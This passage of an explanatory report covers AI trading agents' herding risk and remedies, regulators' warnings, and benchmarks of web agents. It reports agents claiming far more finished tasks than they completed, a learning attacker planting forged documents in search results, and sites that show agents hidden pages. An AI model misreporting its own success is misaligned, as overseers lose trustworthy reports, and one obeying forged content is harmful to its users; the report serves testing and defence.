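A $\kappa$ of 0.5 doubles the fall, and a $\kappa$ of 0.8 makes it five times as large. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit. In Kohli's main model, each extra sale moves the price by less than the one before, so the spiral dies out.

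By October 1987, investors had put $60–90 billion under portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling shares by formula as prices fell. This selling contributed to the stock market crash that month.

Kohli measures joint selling by how far the agents' own trading pushes the market down over five days, using the size of fall that only 1% of periods exceed. That fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%. Ordinary volatility hardly changed, so a regulator who watched only volatility would have missed the risk.

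With today's concentration of chatbot use, the agents' views were as varied as those of about two independent investors, however many clients they served. One might expect more model providers to help, but they didn't:

| Remedy | Change in joint selling | Change in clients' welfare, in percentage points of return a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | 0% | +0.03 |
| More personal advice | +3% to +6% | +0.16 to +0.41 |
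| Random noise in each agent's view | 0% to +12% | −0.38 to −2.26 |
| Trades spread over 5 days | −24% | +0.40 |
| Different risk thresholds for different clients | −52% | −0.02 |
| A cap on agents' trading once it passes 20% of volume | −35% | 0.00 |
| The last three together | −63% | +0.36 |

Many of the welfare changes are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The evidence that the combination reduces joint selling is much firmer, with a reduction of 59% to 70% under each of 14 alternative assumptions.

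Using different models did not help because the agents' opinions mostly led them to move money from one share to another. The risk check made them all sell the whole market, and it used the same volatility estimate whichever model formed the opinions. Varied thresholds were the best remedy under volatility targets (−65%), while slower trading was the best under loss limits (−34%).

Ross and colleagues' results are compatible with this because their market has a single asset, so traders who agree can only push the whole market. Model diversity also reduced the effect of a provider's failure in Kohli's simulation. Five days of false pessimism in the dominant provider's model, which served 80% of agents, lowered the market by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the same fault occurred at one of ten equal providers.

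In a replay of real share prices, agents managing 10% of the market deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points, and the combined remedy cut this to 2.5 points. In the replay of the slower 2008 crisis, the agents slightly raised the market's lowest point because they sold early and bought back before the bottom.

These results are not a forecast, because Kohli's agents follow fixed rules and aren't language models, and there is no large body of data on how real AI wealth managers trade. The model also leaves out professional traders, who might buy when the agents sell or sell before they do. The levels are unstable too, since what appears to be the same baseline produced joint selling of 1.41% in one set of runs and 1.95% in another. The comparisons between remedies are more dependable because Kohli ran each pair on identical market histories and clients.

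### Warnings from the Bank of England

In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026). She warned that agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they respond alike to the same triggers, especially if their objectives drift from those they were given. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

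Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). A year earlier, he had told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

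The two statements are compatible, since one describes the present and the other a possible future. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that Hall had already raised both collusion and volatility in a 2024 speech. The Bank now thinks these risks might matter sooner. In its 2026 letter to Parliament, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, it expects them to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms deploy more advanced AI. By late November, the whole committee was examining what happens when agents at different institutions react to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

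These are informed judgements about a risk. Simulations in this area provide stronger evidence for the mechanism than for the timing or size of any market move.

### Circuit breakers and kill switches

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far or too fast. US exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The 7% rule halted trading on four days in March 2020.

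The five-second pause in 2010 is the best-known evidence in favour of trading pauses. It was far too short for a person to reconsider anything, but long enough for other programs' buy orders to arrive while selling was on hold. However, it is only one event, and nobody can test what would have happened that afternoon without the pause.

A trading pause can work if buyers are only temporarily missing. It may do less once market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, have pulled out. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* derives a threshold of stress at which market making collapses, and a range in which the market's state depends on its history, so conditions that would have kept market makers trading may not be enough to bring them back.

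Circuit breakers trap people who need to sell, and traders who see a halt coming may rush to sell before it. China introduced a breaker in January 2016 that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The breaker closed the market on two of its first four days, and the authorities then suspended it. In Kohli's simulation, the strictest cap on agents' trading reduced joint selling by 59% but was active on 54% of days, so it was in effect an ordinary restriction on trade. A looser cap, combined with slower trading and varied thresholds, was active on only 0.7% of days.

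A kill switch cancels the open orders of one firm or program and blocks new ones. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, needed one on 1 August 2012, when faulty software sent millions of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Somebody has to recognize the fault quickly for the switch to help, and using it can leave the firm holding positions it can no longer sell.

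Breeden raises the possibility of guardrails that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reports that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called in September for a kill switch. But suddenly switching off a widely used model could itself thin the market, much as the loss of buyers did in 2010, if the model handled a large share of buying as well as selling.

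### Why a shop has no such brake

An exchange can halt trading in a contract because every order for it passes through one place. No operator can pause all the shops that an agent might visit, and although each shop can close its own checkout, few would choose to stop selling. A market also has a public price, so a 7% fall is easy to detect. If thousands of agents buy a slightly worse kettle because its listing has a badge, no comparable public figure would show it.

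Pausing also does little to help a shopping agent. In the 2010 flash crash, a five-second halt in trading gave buyers a chance to return, but an agent that goes back to a shopping page after five minutes will find the preselected warranty still selected. Mistakes are also harder to undo, because exchanges could cancel the absurd trades together that evening, while shoppers have to return their purchases one at a time.

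The developer of a widely used agent has the nearest thing to a brake, because it could stop every copy at once or limit how many orders they send to one seller in an hour. But the developer sees only its own agents, and the seller is affected by the total orders from all agents. Kohli's trading cap has the same problem, because no single platform knows how much the others are selling. To get around this, each platform contributes an encrypted subtotal, and the regulator learns only the sum, with random noise added to protect clients. With ten million simulated clients, a cap based on the noisy sum worked as well as one based on exact figures, but with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on an extra 23% of days.

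## Testing agents on sites that change and respond

The developer of a shopping agent would rather find its weaknesses before release than stop every copy afterwards. Most evidence about such weaknesses comes from benchmarks, which differ in how much of a website they keep fixed while the agent works.

### What each kind of test holds fixed

The most rigid tests use frozen copies of web pages. Mind2Web, a 2023 benchmark, contains recordings of people doing tasks on 137 websites and compares an agent's choice at each step with the person's. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Illusion of Progress?* that the copies are incomplete, so the agent can only follow the recorded route. An agent that would have found a kettle through the search box gets no credit if the person used the menu.

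A sandbox is a working replica of a website that researchers host themselves, so agents can explore it freely. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *WebForge* that most sandboxes are too clean because they lack the pop-ups, cookie notices and delays of the real web.

Live tests send the agent to real websites. Other tests keep the task the same and deliberately vary the site. DynWeb, for example, changes a page just before the agent acts. DECEPTICON sets traps for agents, but the traps don't change in response to what agents do. In the rarest kind of test, an opponent revises its methods after seeing what the agent did.

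| Test | What stays fixed | What a high score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | the pages and the expected route | the agent picks sensible next steps | whether it can recover from a mistake or find another route |
| Sandbox | the site and its data | the agent can finish whole tasks | interruptions and unfamiliar designs |
| Live site | the wording of the task | the agent coped with these sites at that time | next month's sites, and whether a rival agent saw the same pages |
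| Controlled variants | the task and its data | success doesn't depend on one design | changes nobody thought to include |
| Adaptive opponent | the rules of the contest | the agent resists this opponent for a few rounds | opponents with more time or different information |

Testing an agent on live websites exposes it to drift and A/B tests, but the sites hardly respond to the agent itself. Online-Mind2Web, a live benchmark by Xue and colleagues, has 300 tasks on 136 websites. One run makes about two visits per site, far too few for a ranking algorithm to learn from.

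### How live tests decay

In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) checked 780 Mind2Web tasks against the live web about a year after the benchmark's release and found that 96 (12%) no longer worked. The sample excluded tasks that mentioned specific dates or times, so the loss across the whole benchmark was probably higher.

Pan and colleagues dropped another 142 tasks that were ambiguous or hard to score and kept 542 for a live version, Mind2Web-Live. They had to repair 18 of these within three months, a rate of about 13% a year, which is close to the first estimate.

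Xue and colleagues later sampled 650 Mind2Web tasks and judged 47% of them invalid or out of date. At a loss of 12% a year, only 23% would be lost after two years. Part of the difference arises because Xue and colleagues also counted tasks whose recorded route had changed, even if an agent could still reach the goal another way.

WebCanvas scores agents at checkpoints that every route through a site must pass, so its tests can still work when the routes change. To find top-rated upcoming adventure films on a review site, for example, an agent has to reach the page of upcoming films, filter by genre and sort the results, but it can filter and sort in either order. Where possible, the test identifies a checkpoint by the page's web address, because a redesign is less likely to change the address than a button.

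A frozen test can also rank agents differently from a live one. Pan and colleagues compared the two on 40 tasks. On the frozen pages, MindAct, a model trained on Mind2Web's recordings, chose the right step 44.3% of the time, compared with 28.4% for GPT-4. On the live sites, MindAct passed 25.5% of the checkpoints and GPT-4 passed 41.1%. Step accuracy and checkpoints passed are different measures, though, and the agents were close on whole live tasks, with MindAct completing three and GPT-4 four. The reversal is a good reason to distrust a lead on frozen pages, but 40 tasks are too few to show how misleading such leads usually are.

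On a changing site, the correct answer to a task can change as well as the route to it. Many benchmarks avoid this by including only questions with permanent answers, which excludes most shopping tasks. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) instead has 130 search tasks with fixed rules for checking whatever answer the agent finds. If the task is to furnish a room from IKEA within a budget, a program checks the total and whether the cited pages support each item. Human reviewers found that 99% of these programs' judgements were correct. The tasks and programs took at least 1,000 hours of human work, which limits how many such tests researchers can build.

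Tasks that involve actions are harder to judge automatically. Xue and colleagues' automatic judge, which reviews the agent's screenshots, agreed with people about 85% of the time. Small differences between live scores therefore mean little. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the nine best results on Online-Mind2Web ranged from 36.3% to 42.3%. With 300 tasks, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, not counting error from wrong judgements or changes to the sites between runs.

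### How repairs made WebVoyager scores incomparable

WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, became a common way to advertise web agents. Its creators didn't maintain the tasks, so each developer repaired them differently. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) audited all the tasks and compared how developers had used them.

Three developers disclosed how many tasks they had removed. The last column recalculates their scores with every removed task counted as a failure.

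| Agent | Tasks kept | Reported success | Success out of all 643 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 588 | 89% | 81.4% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | 85.8% | 84.7% |
| Convergence | 640 | 82% | 81.6% |

Browser Use has the highest reported score but the lowest recalculated one. The recalculation is harsh, since some of the removed tasks may have been impossible, but Akkil and colleagues found that many of the 55 tasks Browser Use called impossible were merely difficult. Skyvern kept more tasks but made some of them easier. For example, it lowered the rating required in a cookie recipe task from five stars to 4.5. OpenAI and Google also removed tasks before testing their agents, Operator and Project Mariner, but did not disclose how many.

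More than 75 tasks contained dates that had passed. One team moved them forward by eight months, but many others didn't explain what they had done. The new date can change how many steps a task takes, because an agent may have to click through a calendar one month at a time. An agent's location can also affect the task, because some sites vary their layout by country and European visitors often have to deal with a cookie notice first. Most developers didn't report where their agents ran.

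The scoring varied as well. Browser Use's staff reviewed only the runs that their software had marked as failed or unknown, so their corrections could raise the score but not lower it.

Akkil and colleagues' revised benchmark specifies a website for each task, sets dates relative to the day of the test and gives written criteria for success. Operator completed 68.6% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. The gap reflects more than inflation in the reported score, because the revision also replaced easy tasks with harder ones and failed any agent that found the answer on a different site. Most of the researchers work for Emergence AI, which developed a competing agent.

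Operator's success rate ranged from 100% on Apple's website to 35% on Booking.com, so the choice of sites can matter as much as the choice of agent. The choice of tasks matters too. Xue and colleagues tested a very simple agent that ran one Google search and opened a result. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

### One site in six versions

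Live sites change too slowly and unpredictably for a controlled experiment. In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six interfaces modelled on different eras of the web. The articles, products and goals are the same in every version, but the layout, the underlying code and sometimes the steps needed to reach a goal differ. For example, the search box may move or an advertisement may pop up. The benchmark has 231 goals, which makes 1,386 tasks across the six versions.

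The table shows how two models' success rates varied across the versions. Each model used either the accessibility tree (a text outline of the page's buttons, links and headings) or screenshots with labels on the elements it could click.

| Model | Input | Worst version | Best version | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B | text outline | 19.4% | 27.5% | 8.1 points |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B | marked screenshots | 2.6% | 21.4% | 18.8 points |
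| Gemma-3 12B | text outline | 15.2% | 21.7% | 6.5 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | marked screenshots | 7.4% | 14.8% | 7.4 points |

People completed 97.1% of the tasks in every version. Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents relying on vision are more vulnerable to redesigns. The evidence is strong for Qwen but weak for Gemma, whose scores varied across versions by nearly the same amount with either input. Qwen's vision agent did worst on the three oldest designs, perhaps because its training data contained few such pages. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about how it would handle future designs.

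Agents that read text generalized poorly when they trained on a single version of a site. Without extra training, Qwen-3 4B scored 18.8% on the fifth version, which has a modern design. After training only on the oldest version, it scored 23.0% on that version but 9.7% on the fifth. Training on the first five versions instead raised its score on the unseen sixth from 23.0% to 29.7%.

Training on several versions would normally require people to demonstrate every task on each version. Ishmam and Marino avoided this by having people refine one general plan per goal, which a stronger agent then followed on every version. That agent succeeded in 757 of 768 training tasks. A developer could use the same method after a shop's redesign, as long as the plan still made sense on the new site. The tested models are small, so the study doesn't show whether the strongest current agents are equally brittle.

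### Breaking one part of a site at a time

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of change reduce agents' performance most. They built ten websites with 149 tasks and ran every task in a clean setting and six altered ones. The scores below are the average share of checkpoints that eight models passed.

| Setting | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|
| Clean | 54% |
| Extra or misleading elements in the page's code | 50% |
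| Elements resized, rotated or moved | 46% |
| 35% of actions fail at random | 46% |
| Pop-ups interrupt the task | 43% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31% |
| Some buttons need a double click, with no notice | 26% |

Agents coped fairly well with untidy pages but badly with a changed rule, often repeating an action that no longer worked. The notice helped some models more than others. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.0% of checkpoints with it and 28.9% without it. The human testers, who were computer science students, passed every checkpoint in all seven settings and averaged about eight steps per task.

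Few real shops require a double click, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how ordinary redesigns affect agents. But A/B tests can also change what an action does, for example by making "Buy now" charge a saved card immediately instead of opening the basket. An agent that doesn't check the result of its click could miss this.

When the click rule changed, the agents also reported finishing up to 5.3 times as many tasks as they actually had. A company that relied on its agents' reports might not notice that a redesign had broken the agents.

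*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) changes one control at a time. Its six Russian-language websites can show the same date field as a pop-up calendar, a calendar that is always open or a text box. The user's request and the conditions for success stay the same. Each site records what happened, such as the date the agent selected, so the benchmark doesn't need an AI judge. It has 65 original tasks and 87 variants.

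For an agent $h$ and a control $w$, the sensitivity to the control's design is

$$\Delta_{h,w} = S_h(\text{original tasks}) - S_h(\text{variants})$$

where $S_h$ is the agent's success rate and the original tasks are those that have variants of that control. This is the number a developer would want before sending an agent to shops that run A/B tests. The public leaderboard doesn't yet score originals and variants separately, so nobody has reported it.

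The leaderboard shows how much an agent's reports of its own success depend on the software around the model. Running in the program OpenManus, GPT-5.6-luna reported finishing every task, but the site's records confirmed only 59%. In another program, OpenHands, it reported finishing 63.8% and actually finished 62.5%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, also in OpenHands, underreported its success, at 46.1% when it had finished 57.2%. Each combination of model and program ran only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

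WebForge, Yuan and colleagues' benchmark, is less precise but more varied. Language models generate its websites, with pop-ups, cookie notices and simulated delays. Gemini 3 Pro solved 75.9% of its 934 tasks and GPT-5.2 solved 59.5%. Before a task enters the benchmark, an AI agent has to complete it by following a known solution, and about a quarter of the generated tasks failed this check. The check removes broken tasks, but it could also remove working ones that agents find especially hard, which would make the benchmark too easy.

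### Opponents that learn between rounds

None of these sites changes in response to what an agent does. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI search agents against an attacker that learns. The agents use a sealed copy of the web to answer questions that require several searches. For each question, the attacker adds a forged document to the search results.

The attacker keeps a pool of up to ten written strategies. After each round, a language model compares attacks that worked with attacks that failed and writes improved versions. New strategies can replace weaker or similar ones, and the attacker drops any that never work. To defend the agent, the researchers add descriptions of the attacker's known strategies to its instructions.

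Wang and colleagues test two conditions. In one, the defence is a round behind, so the agent knows about the previous strategies but not the new ones. In the other, it is up to date. They use three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of questions that the agent answers correctly without the forged document influencing its reasoning.
- The adoption rate is the share in which the agent accepts forged material as evidence.
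- The paralysis rate is the share in which the agent notices a contradiction, can't resolve it and refuses to answer.

The table shows accuracy on 100 questions from HotpotQA, one of three question sets. The fixed attack is AuthChain, the stronger of two existing methods.

| Model | No attack | Fixed attack, defence up to date | Evolving, round 1, no defence | Evolving, round 3, defence a round behind | Evolving, round 3, defence up to date |
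|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | 90% | 48% | 28% | 35% | 42% |
| Qwen3-Max | 92% | 69% | 20% | 22% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88% | 56% | 11% | 9% | 13% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 93% | 68% | 45% | 47% | 38% |
| GLM-5.1 | 92% | 89% | 30% | 79% | 82% |

Every model with an up-to-date defence was less accurate under the evolved attack than under the fixed one. The fixed attack barely affected GLM-5.1, which also resisted the evolved attack far better than the other models once it had a defence. Kimi-K2.5's accuracy was 68% under the fixed attack but 38% under the evolved one, a drop that a developer who tested only the fixed attack would have missed.

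Accuracy didn't fall steadily over the rounds. In the condition where the defence lags, the agents had no defence in the first round, which explains why GLM-5.1's accuracy rose from 30% in that round to 78% in the next. Between rounds 2 and 3 in the same condition, accuracy fell in about half of the combinations of model and question set and rose in the others. With 100 questions in each, many of these changes are too small to distinguish from chance.

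Because both sides changed in every round, the scores can't show how much the attacker improved. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a separate test with a fixed defence, and accuracy in the tested settings was lower in round 3 than in round 1. This drop is better evidence that the attacker was learning.

The evolving attacks mostly worked by preventing an answer. When the defence lagged, the fixed attack led DeepSeek-V3.2 to accept forged evidence in 55% of the HotpotQA questions and left it unable to answer in 8%. By round 3, the evolving attack led it to accept forged evidence in only 6% but left it unable to answer in 81%. A refusal is usually less harmful than a confident mistake, although a competitor might only want to stop an agent from buying a rival's product.

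Both sides had more information than they would outside the laboratory. The attacker learned from the agent's full reasoning, while a real website could record only its requests and clicks. The defender received a written account of the attacker's methods. Forged documents are also a different problem from a shop testing its checkout, so these percentages don't carry over to shopping, though the method could. A benchmark could let a simulated shop adjust its pages using only purchases and clicks, then measure how much users lose over many rounds. That would come close to measuring policy regret, particularly if researchers reran the test from the start with different agents.

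### Traps that still lack tests

*AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, sorts hostile web content into six types by what it targets: the agent's perception, reasoning, memory, actions, interactions with other agents, or influence on the person supervising it. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* quotes Franklin as saying that attacks of every type have been demonstrated, but the paper describes traps for groups of agents and for human supervisors as more theoretical.

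According to The Decoder, many of the trap categories have no standard benchmark, and the researchers call for test suites and automated attackers. Franklin and colleagues also describe a trap that would undermine ordinary testing, in which a website recognizes an AI agent and shows it a page that human visitors never see. A person checking the site in a normal browser would find nothing wrong.

### How to check whether a site responds to an agent

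An outsider can't see a shop's algorithms but can compare what it shows to different visitors. Groundwork Collaborative did this for human shoppers on Instacart. An audit of a site's response to agents also has to vary the visitor's history:

1. Choose one task and one main outcome in advance, such as whether the agent fails to buy a suitable kettle for 40 dollars or less.
2. Create many separate browser profiles and randomly choose half of them to be returning visitors. The agent uses these for several ordinary visits on earlier days. The others stay fresh, with no cookies or history.
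3. Keep everything else the same, including the model version, instructions, browser, language, location and type of internet connection.
4. Start a fresh session and a returning session at the same moment, so that a sale or price change affects both. Randomize which computer runs which session, and the order if they can't start together.
5. Run some pairs in which both sessions are fresh. These show how much results vary because of the shop's random tests, and can reveal faults in the procedure.
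6. Have people do the same task at the same times and from the same places. Compare the first prices, product order and preselected options they see with those shown to the agents, since people and agents soon click on different things.

If returning sessions differ from fresh ones more than chance would explain, the site is probably using the visitor's history. If agents and people see different first pages, the site is probably treating them differently. To find out which behaviour matters, auditors can also assign histories at random. Half of the returning profiles could always buy the first suitable product, while the other half always compare ten. Any reliable difference between the two groups on a later, identical task would then come from how the agent had behaved.

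The number of sessions depends on the difference the auditors want to detect. For failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

sessions. The 1.96 is the same threshold as in A/B tests, and the 0.84 gives the audit 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Telling a 10% failure rate from 15% takes about 680 sessions per group. Telling 10% from 20% takes about 200, and telling 10% from 12% takes more than 3,800.

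The formula assumes independent sessions, so auditors can't send one returning profile to the shop 680 times. A profile tends to stay in the same version of each A/B test, which makes its results similar across sessions. With $m$ sessions per profile and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the required number of sessions is multiplied by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With ten sessions per profile and a correlation of 0.3, auditors would need about 2,500 sessions instead of 680.

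Detecting a difference in prices can take fewer sessions than detecting a difference in failure rates. If a kettle's price has a standard deviation of 1.50 dollars across sessions, about 140 sessions per group are enough to detect an average difference of 50 cents.

### What an audit can't detect

An audit that compares what fresh agents, returning agents and people see misses any response that affects them all equally. Suppose a ranking algorithm learns from millions of agents' purchases and then shows all visitors the same order. The audit would find no difference between the groups, even if the agents' purchases had changed the ranking. The shop itself could test for this by leaving agents' purchases out of the ranking data in some randomly chosen regions.

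A site can still recognize an agent that uses a fresh profile. The FP-Agent study identified agents by how they typed and scrolled, so a shop could treat an agent differently on its first visit. Comparing agents with people might reveal this, unless the site also recognized the audit and behaved normally while it lasted. An audit that made hundreds of similar visits from one network would be easy to spot.

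If a site treats agents differently from people, testers can't tell why from the difference alone. Agents might see higher prices because someone wrote a rule to charge them more, or because a pricing algorithm had learned that visitors who don't scroll rarely leave without buying.

If the audit finds no difference, a small one may still exist. With 680 sessions per group and a 10% failure rate in both, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.2 percentage points. The result also applies only to the task and weeks that the auditors chose, and a site that takes longer than that to adapt would look as if it didn't respond.

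The audit can change the site. More than a thousand visits to a kettle's page without a purchase could push the kettle down the ranking or distort an A/B test. Spreading the visits over many products and several weeks reduces this effect but gives the site more time to change for other reasons.
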